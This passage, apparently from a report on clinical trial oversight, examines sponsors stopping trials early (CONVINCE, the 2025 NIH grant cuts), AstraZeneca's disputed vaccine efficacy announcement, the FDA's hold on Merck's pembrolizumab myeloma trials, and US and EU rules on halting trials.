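When the trial closed, 364 people on verapamil and 365 on the standard drugs had had a primary outcome event, for a total of 729, or 32% of the number planned. The American College of Cardiology's *Controlled ONset Verapamil INvestigation of Cardiovascular Endpoints Trial* (2010) gives a hazard ratio of 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.18. The investigators had agreed in advance to call the treatments equivalent only if the whole interval lay between 0.86 and 1.16, so the trial did not show equivalence.

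The trial missed the equivalence limit by just 0.02, but with so few events it had about a 1 in 20 chance of showing equivalence even if the treatments were identical. The confidence interval was about as wide as the whole range that counted as equivalent, so it could fit inside only if the observed hazard ratio was within about half a percent of 1.

More time would have helped, but five years would probably not have been enough to reach 2,246 events. Participants had averaged three years in the trial, which implies about 243 events a year. The table uses that rate and the usual formula for the precision of a hazard ratio.

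| When the trial ends | Main events | Confidence interval if the hazard ratio stays at 1.02 | Chance of showing equivalence if the treatments are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2000, as it did | 729 | 0.88 to 1.18 | 5% |
| After one more year | About 970 | 0.90 to 1.16 | 29% |
| After five years, as planned | About 1,200 | 0.91 to 1.14 | 48% |
| At the planned number of events | 2,246 | 0.94 to 1.11 | 89% |

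(The rows for one more year and for five years are probably a little pessimistic, because heart attacks and strokes become more common as people age.)

Based on these figures, the trial would have had a roughly even chance of producing an answer on its original timetable if the sponsor had not closed it. Reaching the full number of events would have taken about six more years.

Black made a stronger claim, telling HealthDay that the trial was "within a few events" of showing that verapamil was better and that the company would not have stopped it if it had known. At most, that is true of heart attacks, which were 18% less common on verapamil (hazard ratio 0.82, interval 0.65 to 1.03). Strokes were 15% more common, and the main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, was about equally common in both groups. More people on verapamil also went into hospital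 with heart failure (hazard ratio 1.30, interval 1.00 to 1.69). A sponsor that had seen all these results would have had little commercial reason to continue.

The trial had another weakness that more time would not have fixed. By the end, about 40% of participants in each group had stopped taking their blinded medication. In most trials, stopping medication hides a benefit, but in an equivalence trial it makes equivalence easier to show and the result less convincing.

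### Whether the company broke faith with participants

The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the unfinished trial in April 2003 with an editorial by Bruce Psaty, a heart specialist, and Drummond Rennie, one of the journal's deputy editors. According to AP, they argued that medical research involves a moral responsibility that "transcends quarterly business plans". Rennie complained that patients had given "their energy, their blood, their bodies" and the company had then dropped them. He told HealthDay that a company must take on this obligation when it buys another. Psaty predicted that such closures would discredit companies and make it harder to recruit for trials.

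Fernandez Lynch and Mohammad (2026), in *Institutional Review Board Obligations Regarding Study Funding Sufficiency*, point out that the prospect of useful knowledge justifies exposing participants to risk for the sake of future patients. If a trial ends too soon to answer its question, that justification is lost after participants have already taken the risk. Consent forms often say that the sponsor may end the trial at any time for any reason, but participants who read this may still reasonably assume that the trial has enough money to finish.

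In the sponsor's defense, nobody can oblige a company to fund a trial indefinitely. Searle had already spent about $50 million, and each further year would have used money that could have paid for other research. *In Global Health Research, Is It Legitimate To Stop Clinical Trials Early* defends stopping on these grounds. It proposes that sponsors be able to move resources from a running trial to a more promising one, especially when new candidates arrive faster than anyone can set up sites to test them, as may soon happen with malaria vaccines.

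Evans and Pocock (2001), in *Societal responsibilities of clinical trial sponsors*, considered a similar defence of a company that had ended FAME, a trial of a cholesterol drug in elderly people, because a rival's trial would finish first. They concluded that a poor commercial return is not generally a legitimate reason to stop a trial. But they took the mitigating arguments seriously, including that one large trial might settle the question for the whole class of drugs. They thought it worse for a company to design a trial that could hide its drug's inferiority than to stop one for commercial reasons.

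The sponsor's argument is a good reason not to run CONVINCE for six more years to reach 2,246 events, but a poor reason not to pay for the remaining two years of a five-year plan. Searle had set the five-year limit when it started the trial, and participants could expect the company to keep to it. The company might still have had a good case for moving the money elsewhere, but it gave no reasons, so no one could judge.

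Participants may have felt less betrayed than Rennie did on their behalf. They had received free drugs and medical care, and Black told the AP that most were understanding about the closure. But this was an investigator's impression, and many participants may not have known how little the trial could show after closing early.

CONVINCE drew attention because of its size, but sponsors end many trials for business reasons. Among 2,202 cardiovascular trials that ended early, *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* found 262 that closed because of a sponsor or business decision and 186 that closed for futility. Poor recruitment was the most common reason. Among 312 discontinued drug trials in China, *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* found 84 that ended for commercial or strategic reasons and only 11 that ended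 on a monitoring committee's advice. Fernandez Lynch and Mohammad describe how Roche recently ended a trial in children with a rare genetic disorder after seven had enrolled. The company said it had made trade-offs to increase the value of its "overall portfolio".

### The grants that NIH ended in 2025

In 2025 NIH withdrew money from trials on a much larger scale. According to Scientific American, the cuts followed the Trump administration's drive to reduce costs and end funding for studies "misaligned" with its priorities. Fernandez Lynch and Mohammad add that the administration cut funding to some universities to punish them for alleged legal violations unrelated to the research.

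Axios' *NIH cuts impacted 74,000 clinical trial patients* (2025) cites a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which found that NIH ended grants for 383 of the 11,008 trials it was funding, or 3.5%, between 28 February and 15 August 2025. More than 14% of infectious disease trials lost funding, against about 5% of cardiovascular trials. Anupam Jena, who co-wrote the study, objected much as Rennie had in 2003, telling Axios that "you've broken a commitment to those individuals".

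The figure of 74,000 participants covers only some of the people affected. POZ's *NIH funding cuts disrupt clinical trials affecting 74000 participants* reports that 74,311 people were in trials that had finished recruiting but were still active, so some may have been in the middle of treatment. There were 43 such trials, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *NIH Research Grant Terminations Disrupted Nearly 400 Active Clinical Trials* (2025). More than a third of the 383 disrupted trials were still recruiting, and the total leaves out their participants. Another 36% had finished collecting data. Their participants' treatment was not interrupted, but there may be no money to analyse or publish the results, a problem that also delayed the British hormone trial WISDOM.

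Losing a grant does not always close a trial, since investigators may find other money or win the grant back. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that the terminations were "void and illegal" and ordered NIH to restore some of the grants (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). In November AONL's *Thousands affected by cuts to NIH-funded clinical trials* (2025) reported that some grants had resumed while litigation continued, and *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* describes many awards as still frozen or under review. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health* reports that legal action reversed some or most of the cancellations, but adds that an interruption can damage a trial beyond repair. Restored funding cannot make up for months of missed treatment or follow-up.

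Publicly funded trials remained under pressure in 2026. Congress rejected a proposed 40% cut to NIH and gave it a small increase instead, but experts said the steady total hides deeper disruption (Kim's *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026)). In July a sister agency, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, ended dozens of grants, many of which it had already delayed indefinitely (Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* (2026)). The administration has also considered rules that would give political appointees the final say on research grants. One analysis estimated that those rules could end 5,000 clinical trials (Vergano's *Proposed White House regulations could kill 5,000 clinical trials, analysis finds* (2026)).

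There is no sign that monitoring committees were involved in the 2025 terminations. The government's reasons concerned topics, costs and universities, and a committee's knowledge of interim results is not relevant to any of these. If the Greenberg condition had applied across NIH, the agency would have needed a recommendation from advisers to close any trial.

### What could keep a trial going

A committee veto over continuing the trial would have been useless in CONVINCE, because the sponsor wanted to stop. The Greenberg condition fits the problem better, but a company could formally comply with it while withholding the money the trial needs. A trial can only be kept going if someone has committed the funding before the sponsor loses interest.

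Review boards could ask for that commitment, since no trial can start without their approval. Fernandez Lynch and Mohammad want boards to withhold approval in most cases until a study has full funding. They examined the public materials of 20 leading US research institutions, and only two mentioned adequate funding as something the board would consider. They also suggest that boards seek certifications from sponsors and require notice of any material change in funding.

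These checks would identify companies that start a trial without enough money to finish it. They would have done less for CONVINCE, which ended when the company's priorities changed, because Searle could presumably have certified in 1996 that it had the funds. A stronger commitment would be for the sponsor to deposit the cost of the planned follow-up in an account that neither it nor any later buyer of the company could use for anything else. That would tie up a lot of money and lead some companies to run fewer or smaller trials, so it makes most sense for large trials whose results matter to many patients.

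Worst Pills, Best Pills' *The Calcium Channel Blocker Verapamil (COVERA HS) For High Blood Pressure* (2003), a consumer newsletter article, proposed that every consent form state that the trial will not stop for commercial reasons, so that participants could sue a company that broke this promise. The threat of lawsuits might deter some companies from stopping trials early, but a court award years later would not recover the missing data, and few participants could show much financial loss.

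Notice periods would help more modestly. A year's notice in CONVINCE would have raised the chance of showing equivalence from about 5% to 29%, which is still poor. It would mainly have given time to look for another funder and to move 16,000 people safely onto other treatment. Notice might have mattered more for the NIH trials that were still treating people, particularly if the original budgets had set aside money for an orderly end. Fernandez Lynch and Mohammad cite a working group that recommended such budgets after companies abruptly ended several Alzheimer's trials in 2018 and 2019.

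A duty to follow participants to the end would have suited CONVINCE best, because the trial had already reached its enrolment target. Evans and Pocock raised the idea for FAME, where the sponsor could have stopped enrolling, finished following its existing patients and combined their results with those of the rival trial. In CONVINCE, the sponsor would also have had to keep supplying the study drugs. If participants had gone back to whatever their own doctors prescribed, the two groups would have become steadily more alike, and verapamil might have appeared equivalent because hardly anyone was still taking it.

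## The AstraZeneca vaccine trial: the committee disputed the company's account

In March 2021 the committee monitoring AstraZeneca's US trial of a Covid-19 vaccine objected to the company's announcement of the results, which the members thought made the vaccine look better than the latest data did. They did not want the trial to stop. The public knew of the objection within hours, whereas nobody outside CONVINCE learned what its monitoring committee thought of that trial's closure.

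### The trial and its committee

The trial randomly assigned 32,451 adults in the United States, Chile and Peru to two doses of the vaccine or a saltwater placebo, four weeks apart. Two-thirds got the vaccine. The main outcome was symptomatic Covid-19, confirmed by a laboratory test and starting at least 15 days after the second dose. Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces the rate of illness, so at 79% efficacy vaccinated people fall ill at 21% of the placebo group's rate. The trial would succeed if efficacy was statistically significant and at least 50%. The plan allowed an interim analysis after 75 confirmed cases and the primary analysis after 150. Reviewers had to confirm each case, so at any moment some possible cases were awaiting a decision.

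AstraZeneca was the sponsor, but the US government paid for much of the work, partly through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the NIH institute that Anthony Fauci directed. In June 2020 NIAID appointed a single 11-member committee to monitor all the Covid-19 vaccine trials the government was funding. The committee formally advised a three-person oversight group for each trial, with one person each from NIAID, another government funder and the company, according to *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*, an account by Joffe, Babiker and other committee members and staff.

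Ellenberg was one of the committee's 11 members. In *Data and Safety Monitoring Boards for Trials of COVID-19 Vaccines*, slides for a talk on 5 March, Ellenberg (2021) wrote that the companies had "for the most part" been very responsive to the committee's recommendations.

### From 79% to 74%

The committee first saw the 79% efficacy figure in data up to 17 February. The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a reprint of a *Washington Post* article, reports that members considered the figure "unstable" because so many possible cases were unresolved. At a later meeting, the committee saw data up to 16 March, which showed 75% efficacy. It advised releasing the data to the company, but warned that 33 cases still needed a decision and that efficacy could fall to 69%.

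Press accounts differ on what else the committee advised. According to The Nation Thailand, it "strongly recommended" that the company work through the 33 cases. Insurance Journal (2021), also citing the *Post*, reported that the committee strongly recommended including the lower figures in the public statement. If Insurance Journal is right, AstraZeneca rejected explicit advice about its announcement. If the advice concerned only the cases, the company may have thought it could publish the earlier figure while reviewers finished their work.

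On Sunday 21 March, AstraZeneca showed US officials the results it planned to announce. On Monday it reported efficacy of 79%, based on 141 cases. Its *AZD1222 US Phase III Trial Met Primary Efficacy Endpoint in Preventing COVID-19* gives no cut-off date or confidence interval and does not mention that newer data existed. NIH's own announcement, which NATAP reproduced, gave a figure of 78.9%.

Late that Monday the committee wrote to the company and government officials, complaining that AstraZeneca had released the most favourable figure instead of the most recent and complete one. It said decisions like this erode public trust in science.

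Early on Tuesday 23 March, NIAID made the complaint public. It warned in a statement, quoted in CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*, that the company might have used outdated information that gave "an incomplete view of the efficacy data". The statement contained no figures, but they came out the same day, when the *Post* obtained the letter. AstraZeneca replied in its *Update following statement by NIAID on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data* that its figure came from a planned interim analysis with a cut-off of 17 February, and promised the primary analysis within 48 hours.

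AstraZeneca published that analysis on Thursday 25 March, reporting 76% efficacy. In September, after reviewers had settled the last cases, *Phase 3 Safety and Efficacy of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) Covid-19 Vaccine* (Falsey, Sobieszczyk and Hirsch, 2021) reported a final figure of 74.0%.

| Source of the figure | Data up to | Confirmed cases | Efficacy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
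| Company's announcement, 22 March | 17 February | 141 | 79% (not given) |
| Committee's letter, 22 March | 16 March | Not reported; 33 unresolved | 75%, possibly falling to 69% |
| Company's revised figure, 25 March | 5 March | 190; 14 unresolved | 76% (68% to 82%) |
| Trial report, September | 5 March | All cases resolved | 74.0% (65.3% to 80.5%) |

The final figure lies inside the committee's range, so the committee's prediction was not "so far out", as the HIV information charity i-Base claimed when it criticised the committee for attacking the results. The charity was presumably comparing the committee's range with the company's 76%, which did not yet include the last 14 cases.

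The 69% was also closer to a worst case than a prediction. By a rough calculation, efficacy could fall from 75% to 69% only if about two-thirds of the 33 unresolved cases were in the vaccine group. Two-thirds of all participants were in that group, so the cases would divide this way if most were some other illness that the vaccine does not prevent. Reviewers would probably reject many such cases.

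AstraZeneca's 79% figure was not false. With 141 cases, the confidence interval would have run from about 70% to 85%, which includes 74%. But the newer cases were less favourable. For efficacy to drop from 79% to 76%, about 20 of the 49 additional cases must have been in the vaccine group, which suggests an efficacy of about two-thirds among those cases. Chance could explain that, but readers of the company's account could not judge this because they did not know the newer cases existed.

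The company had a fair reason to announce a planned interim result before it had finished checking the primary analysis. But the cut-off for the primary analysis had passed 17 days before the announcement, and the company already had preliminary results from it. The company could have met most of the committee's objection by giving the interim result's February cut-off date and disclosing that it was still checking newer data, which might lower the efficacy figure.

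### Why the committee had a way around the company

The members had agreed in writing to keep their discussions confidential, and none appears to have made a public statement. They did not need to, because they also advised NIAID, which could speak publicly. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reports Fauci's remark that the committee had copied its "rather harsh note" to him. Copying him followed the committee's normal reporting line. NIAID had a reason to speak, since NIH had just publicised the disputed figure. According to IFLScience, Fauci thought the institute could not ignore the letter without risking a later accusation of a cover-up.

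NIAID should perhaps have noticed the problem sooner, because a NIAID statistician attended the committee's closed sessions and the institute had a representative on the oversight group that received the committee's advice. But Fauci told the *Post* he was "shocked" by the letter. Either the warning about the 33 cases had not reached the people preparing Monday's announcement, or they had not thought it important.

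Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine trial was outside the government's programme and had its own committee. If the same dispute had arisen in a trial like this, without government money, the committee's members could have written to the company, asked to meet its senior managers and, if that failed, resigned. They could not have relied on a second recipient of their advice who was free to publish it. Confidentiality agreements would normally have stopped them from telling the press, and some charters forbid public statements outright.

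A committee would also find it difficult to go to the regulator. Even in the government-funded trials, the committee's chair could discuss safety issues with FDA only after a charter amendment, and then only with the company's permission. The amendment would not cover an inflated efficacy figure, which is not a safety issue. The European regulator warned that a committee might turn to the authorities, but that warning applied only to advice to stop a trial.

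FDA would probably catch an exaggerated figure, since it analyses the data itself. But doctors, patients and investors might believe the figure for weeks or months. In the Argos and Celsion trials, outsiders knew what the committees had advised because the companies announced it. A company could usually keep its committee's objection private.

### Whether airing the dispute did more good than harm

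The argument for the public correction is that it worked quickly. On Monday AstraZeneca planned to prepare the primary analysis for FDA "in the coming weeks", but three days later it published the main results. These included a confidence interval and the number of unresolved cases, which the first announcement had left out. Michael Carome, in Public Citizen's *NIAID’s Statement on AstraZeneca’s Vaccine is Remarkable and Troubling*, blamed the company for overstating the result and warned against releasing important findings by press release.

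A vaccine with 74% efficacy also leaves about a quarter more illness among vaccinated people than one with 79%, because they fall ill at 26% of the placebo group's rate rather than 21%. That difference could matter to a government choosing between vaccines.

The three-point difference would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to be vaccinated. Every estimate in the table was far above the 50% the trial required, and nobody in the fully vaccinated group had developed severe Covid-19. Adrian Hill, an Oxford scientist who helped develop the vaccine, called the committee's behaviour "extraordinary". Stephen Evans, a professor at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said that monitoring committees do disagree with investigators about results, but usually in private. He considered the public dispute unprecedented. The Week's *AstraZeneca says revised data shows COVID-19 vaccine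 76 percent effective* quotes an Axios reporter's judgement that three points "isn't much" but that the damage to the vaccine's reputation might be hard to undo.

It is unclear how much damage the dispute did. Several European countries had paused the vaccine the week before over rare blood clots, so any loss of confidence that month had at least two causes. Any harm from the dispute was probably mostly outside the United States, because Americans could not yet get the vaccine. More than 70 other countries had authorised it, and people there were deciding whether to accept a dose when they heard that American experts distrusted the company's data.

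The committee was right to object, and it did so through the proper channel. NIAID handled the dispute less well. In its statement, it called the data outdated without saying by how much, which left readers free to think that the vaccine might not work. Corey (2021) points out in *Behind the Scenes Heroes* that the companies owned the trial data. This may be why NIAID published no figures, but it could still have said that the dispute concerned a few percentage points and that the vaccine appeared to be effective, as Fauci did in interviews.

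NIAID could also have given the company a day to correct the announcement. Waiting would not have harmed Americans, since nobody was about to be vaccinated based on the figure. But the letter might have leaked first and made the institute look complicit. It did leak on Tuesday, although outsiders can't know whether it would have leaked without NIAID's statement. The risk of a leak makes Fauci's choice to publish defensible, but it doesn't justify the statement's vagueness.

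The public account of the dispute is still incomplete. Joffe and colleagues mention it in a single sentence, as "disagreements about results of an interim efficacy analysis". They do not say why the committee wrote the letter, whether all 11 members supported it, or what the members thought of NIAID's statement.

### What publicity can do without formal power

The committee had no power to make AstraZeneca change its announcement, but public criticism led the company to do so in three days. AstraZeneca had strong reasons to respond, because it needed FDA authorisation and public trust in the vaccine. A federal official told the *Post* that the disclosure would hurt the company's credibility with US regulators. Complying also took little extra work, since the newer analysis was almost finished.

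Publicity puts much less pressure on a sponsor that has little left to lose. Argos had already lost most of its value when it decided to continue against its committee's published advice, and continuing was its only hope of recovery. Public criticism of CONVINCE came three years too late to change anything.

The timing also limited the damage to AstraZeneca's trial. The company had already announced the main result, so the committee's letter revealed little that participants did not know. If a trial is still testing its main question, announcing that the committee wants to stop for harm would reveal the interim results. Many participants would leave, as ADAPT's investigators feared theirs would, and the trial might then be unable to answer its question even if the sponsor had good grounds to continue. Publicity could therefore act as a veto without the safeguards of a vote or an appeal. In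 CARET, where the committee split evenly in 1994, a single member who went to the press could have ended the trial despite the objections of half the committee. Publicity would not help a committee that wants its trial to continue, because it cannot make a company keep paying.

Frequent public disputes would also change how committees work. Sponsors might choose more discreet members, insist on stricter confidentiality or share less with the committee. The evidence for such effects is thin because these disputes are rare. David DeMets, who had served on monitoring committees for nearly half a century, told the *Post* that it would be "very uncommon" for a committee to challenge even the content of a news release.

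A private procedure could have prevented this public dispute. *The Essential Role of Data and Safety Monitoring Boards*, an article on Covid-19 vaccine trials, recommends that sponsors act on a committee's advice or, where they reasonably disagree, enter a "robust process for resolution". For announcements, this could simply mean showing the committee a draft and publishing any objection it maintains alongside the result. AstraZeneca gave government officials its results on the Sunday. If the committee had seen the announcement at the same time, it could have asked for the missing cut-off date before anyone published the figure.

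## The pembrolizumab myeloma trials: advice followed by a regulator's order

In June 2017 a monitoring committee advised the drug company Merck to stop enrolling patients in two blood cancer trials, and Merck agreed. Three weeks later the FDA ordered Merck to take everyone in both trials off pembrolizumab. The committee's advice reached the FDA through Merck and led to this order. AstraZeneca's committee, by contrast, had relied on a government institute to publicise its objection.

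### The committee's advice

Pembrolizumab, which Merck sells as Keytruda, releases a brake on immune cells so they can attack tumours. The FDA had already approved it for several cancers, and it earned Merck $1.4 billion in 2016, according to Loftus (2017) in *FDA Suspends Certain Clinical Trials of Merck's Keytruda*. Merck was also testing it in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the white blood cells that make antibodies.

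KEYNOTE-183 enrolled patients whose myeloma had come back or resisted treatment after at least two earlier rounds. KEYNOTE-185 enrolled newly diagnosed patients who could not have a stem cell transplant. All patients received two standard drugs, dexamethasone plus pomalidomide in KEYNOTE-183 and dexamethasone plus lenalidomide in KEYNOTE-185, and a randomly chosen half also received pembrolizumab. There was no placebo, so patients and doctors knew who was getting pembrolizumab. Even in such open trials, FDA expects only the monitoring committee and its statistician to see the trial's overall results by treatment group.

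On 12 June, Merck (2017) announced that it had accepted the committee's advice to pause enrolment in both trials to gather information about "more reports of death" in the Keytruda groups. Patients already in the trials would stay on treatment. *Merck & Co pauses two Ph III Keytruda studies after patient deaths* (2017) reports that the company declined to tell BioPharma-Reporter how many had died.

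There is a reasonable case for keeping existing patients on a drug considered too worrying for new ones. New patients could get the standard drugs outside the trial and lost little by waiting, while someone whose cancer was responding to pembrolizumab might be harmed by stopping. Neither Merck nor the trial reports explained the committee's advice, so it is unclear whether the committee reasoned this way. They also did not mention whether it met again before FDA acted.

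### FDA's order

FDA then asked for an unplanned analysis of both trials, according to the journal version of the KEYNOTE-183 report, *Pembrolizumab plus pomalidomide and dexamethasone* (Mateos, Blacklock and colleagues, 2019). The analysis covered data up to 2 June. On 3 July FDA imposed a clinical hold and required Merck to take every patient in the two trials off pembrolizumab. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that Janet Woodcock, who directed FDA's drug centre, said the agency had "acted swiftly" after Merck provided more information.

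Merck announced the hold on 5 July. According to The ASCO Post's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Three Studies Evaluating Pembrolizumab in Multiple Myeloma* (2017), the hold also covered KEYNOTE-023, an earlier trial. Loftus reported that in KEYNOTE-023, only the patients taking pembrolizumab with lenalidomide and dexamethasone had to stop.

FDA published the death figures on 31 August, 80 days after Merck's first announcement. In September the agency told investigators running other companies' and institutions' trials of similar drug combinations whether they had to stop temporarily or for good. A monitoring committee could not have done this, because it advises only the sponsor of the trials it oversees.

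By a rough calculation, if the excess deaths had continued at the rate seen until 2 June, one or two extra deaths would have occurred across both trials in the three weeks between the pause and the order. That is probably an overestimate, because many patients had already stopped taking pembrolizumab. In KEYNOTE-183, only 44 of the 120 who had started it were still on treatment.

### What the deaths showed

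The table combines figures from FDA (2017) with the final survival results from two entries in the EU Clinical Trials Register, *A Phase III Study of Pomalidomide and Low Dose Dexamethasone* (2021) and *A Phase III Study of Lenalidomide and Low-Dose Dexamethasone* (2021).

| | KEYNOTE-183 | KEYNOTE-185 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on pembrolizumab, to 2 June 2017 | 29 of 125 | 19 of 151 |
| Deaths on standard drugs alone | 21 of 124 | 9 of 150 |
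| Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) | 1.61 (0.91 to 2.85) | 2.06 (0.93 to 4.55) |
| Share of planned deaths | 27% | 14% |
| Final hazard ratio, to August 2020 | 1.84 (1.32 to 2.55) | 1.22 (0.81 to 1.84) |

Neither trial's result was statistically significant when FDA acted, since both intervals included 1. But two trials with results in the same direction are stronger evidence than either alone, as with estrogen and stroke. A rough calculation combining them gives a hazard ratio of about 1.75, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.8. If pembrolizumab had no effect on survival, chance would produce an excess of deaths that large about one time in a hundred.

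The trials also showed little sign of a benefit that could offset the deaths. An earlier study of the KEYNOTE-183 combination, which had no comparison group, found that 60% of patients responded. In KEYNOTE-183, 34% responded with pembrolizumab and 40% without it. In KEYNOTE-185, 64% responded with pembrolizumab and 62% without it.

The trial reports, whose authors included Merck employees, attributed the extra deaths less firmly to the drug. *Pembrolizumab combined with pomalidomide and dexamethasone* (Mateos, Blacklock and colleagues, 2019), the accepted manuscript for KEYNOTE-183, noted that more patients in the pembrolizumab group had high-risk genetic changes (22% against 14%). *Pembrolizumab combined with lenalidomide and dexamethasone for treatment-naive multiple myeloma* (Usmani, Schjesvold and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar imbalance in KEYNOTE-185 (16% against 7%). Both reports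 suggested that such imbalances, along with medical problems unrelated to treatment, might explain the extra deaths.

Their own figures weaken this explanation. When Mateos and colleagues left out the high-risk patients, 13 people had died in each group, but adverse events such as sepsis and heart failure caused nine of the deaths on pembrolizumab and only one on standard drugs. If the groups had differed only in how aggressive their cancers were, most of the extra deaths should have come from the cancer. Doctors who knew which drugs a patient was taking might have classified some deaths differently, but probably not enough to account for the gap.

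Both reports also argued, as Argos had, that immune treatments can take a long time to show a benefit. In KEYNOTE-183 the gap in survival widened instead. Patients assigned to pembrolizumab lived a median of 21.0 months, against 39.6 months for the others. This does not show what longer treatment would have done, because everyone had stopped the drug by July 2017. In KEYNOTE-185 the hazard ratio fell to 1.22, so the early estimate of a doubled hazard was probably too high. However, years of follow-up without the drug would also dilute any harm it had caused.

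The FDA's decision looks right for KEYNOTE-183 and reasonable for KEYNOTE-185. Usmani and colleagues called the interim results inconclusive but judged the balance of benefit and risk unfavourable. These judgements are compatible, because taking patients off a drug that shows no sign of helping them doesn't require proof that it kills people.

### Who can stop a US trial by order

The powers of institutional review boards and FDA to stop a US drug trial come from separate regulations.

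| | Review board, under 21 CFR 56.113 | FDA, under 21 CFR 312.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The research breaks the board's requirements, or participants have suffered unexpected serious harm | Participants face an unreasonable and significant risk; FDA has too little information to assess the risks; the investigators are unqualified; the drug information given to them is misleading; or, in later-stage trials, the design clearly cannot meet its aims |
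| Reach | The sites that the board oversees | All or part of the trial |
| Speed | Immediate. The board must promptly report its reasons to the investigator, the institution and FDA | Immediate, by telephone if necessary. FDA must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days |
| Appeal | The regulation provides none, though an investigator can ask the board to reconsider | The sponsor can ask FDA to reconsider. If it submits a full response to the problems, FDA must answer within 30 days. The trial stays on hold in the meantime |

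FDA normally tries to resolve a problem with the sponsor before it imposes a hold, but it can skip this step if patients face an immediate and serious risk. The grounds for a hold apply more readily to trials that may be harming people, such as the celecoxib prevention trials FDA put on hold in 2004, than to trials that are failing to show a benefit. A poor interim result does not make a trial's design deficient, which helps explain why FDA let Argos continue its trial.

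A review board's power is harder to use in a trial spread over many hospitals. KEYNOTE-183 enrolled 249 patients at 97 centres, an average of fewer than three per centre. A board responsible for a single hospital would typically have known of one death or none, and could not have seen a pattern. Some boards oversee many sites, but they also generally see only blinded data. A board could have suspended the trial at its own sites after Merck's announcement in June, but it would not have known how many people had died in each group.

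### The sponsor's duty to stop and report

The sponsor must also stop a trial without waiting for an order if it determines that its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk to participants. Under 21 CFR 312.56(d), it must discontinue the trials that present the risk as soon as possible, and within five working days of that determination. It must notify FDA, all the review boards and every investigator who has ever taken part, and give FDA a full report of what it did.

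The five days run from the sponsor's determination, not from the committee's advice. If Merck had determined on 12 June that pembrolizumab posed such a risk to these patients, it would have had to stop treatment by 19 June, two weeks before FDA's order. But Merck had said only that it was pausing enrolment to collect information, and nothing public suggests that it had reached that conclusion. The regulation does not limit how long a sponsor may take to decide, and a sponsor can reasonably need time, particularly if it was blind to the results until it received the committee's recommendation.

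A separate regulation, 21 CFR 312.32, sets deadlines for reporting safety findings, including those behind a committee's advice. The sponsor must report a finding to FDA and the investigators within 15 calendar days of deciding that it qualifies. If the drug may have caused an unexpected death or life-threatening event, the sponsor must notify FDA within seven days of first receiving the information.

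The seven-day rule works best for unusual events that doctors can link to a drug one case at a time. Investigators in the two KEYNOTE trials attributed six deaths to pembrolizumab, including two from inflammation of the heart muscle. But the full excess of deaths was visible only when the groups were compared, because elderly people with myeloma also die of pneumonia, sepsis and heart failure without the drug. The FDA says Merck learned of the problem from the committee's recommendation.

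FDA's draft guidance notes that a committee may need stronger evidence to recommend stopping a trial than a sponsor needs to report a possible risk. A recommendation to stop for harm should therefore usually give the sponsor a possible risk to report. The sponsor can include the committee's report and the data behind it, which would give FDA the evidence it needs to decide on a hold. The guidance also asks sponsors to start discussing a potential safety concern with FDA as soon as possible, before they suspend or end the trial, but to act at once if patients need protection.

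### The gap between the data and the power to act

The sponsor is normally the only link between the committee, which sees the deaths in each group, and the bodies that can order a trial to stop. In the KEYNOTE trials this arrangement worked fairly well, because Merck accepted the committee's advice, announced it and gave FDA the information it needed.

Another sponsor could have looked at the same results and decided, as the trial reports later suggested, that the deaths did not necessarily point to a safety problem with the drug. A sponsor that sincerely saw no reasonable possibility in June 2017 that the drug was responsible could have continued the trials without starting either the 15-day or the five-day deadline. FDA asks sponsors to pass on all safety advice, but a sponsor that has already decided the advice is mistaken is the least likely to comply.

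Merck had good reason to cooperate. Pembrolizumab was already a successful drug, and hiding deaths in one disease could have damaged its reputation in all the others. The hold did the company little financial harm; Loftus reported that its shares fell about 1% in after-hours trading. A small company whose only product was in the trial would have had much more to lose.

FDA can ask a sponsor to arrange a meeting between the agency and a monitoring committee, for example when FDA knows of a danger from another trial of the same drug. But that request also goes through the sponsor, and FDA has to know there is a reason to ask. Requiring sponsors to send FDA any advice to stop or pause a trial for harm, and the data behind it, would solve most of this problem. Sponsors could still disagree with the advice, but FDA, which has the power to stop the trial, would know about the disagreement.

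### The European rules

The EU Clinical Trials Regulation (536/2014), which replaced the directive in force in 2017, lets each member state's national authority suspend a trial, revoke its authorisation or require changes, but only in its own country. Unless it must act at once, the authority first asks the sponsor or investigator for an opinion, due within seven days. The regulation does not set up a common route for appealing against a suspension, so challenges fall under national law.

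Sponsors must take urgent safety measures if an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk, and must notify the member states concerned within seven days. If they halt a trial for safety reasons, they have 15 days to report it. These deadlines apply to notifying the authorities, whereas the American five-day deadline applies to stopping the trial. Both systems rely heavily on the sponsor to recognise the danger.

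The KEYNOTE trials had about 130 patients in the European Economic Area, and almost two-thirds of all participants were outside the United States. Both protocols provided for ending the trial early if FDA or another health authority requested it for safety reasons, and Merck closed the treatment phase worldwide. The EU Clinical Trials Register lists FDA's finding as the reason for the closure, rather than a decision by any European authority.

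## What the cases share, and what charters say about disagreement

The monitoring committee's advice did not settle the outcome in any of the seven main trials. Times in the table run from the advice to the decision unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Trial and sponsor | Committee's advice | Who decided | Decision | Time | What limited the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's Health Initiative, estrogen (NHLBI) | Split between stopping and continuing with a warning letter | NIH | Stopped the pills | About 2 months | Very little; a second committee's advice did not bind it |
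| ALLHAT, doxazosin (NHLBI) | Closely split | NHLBI's director | Stopped the drug | 18 days | Only the second panel it chose to consult |
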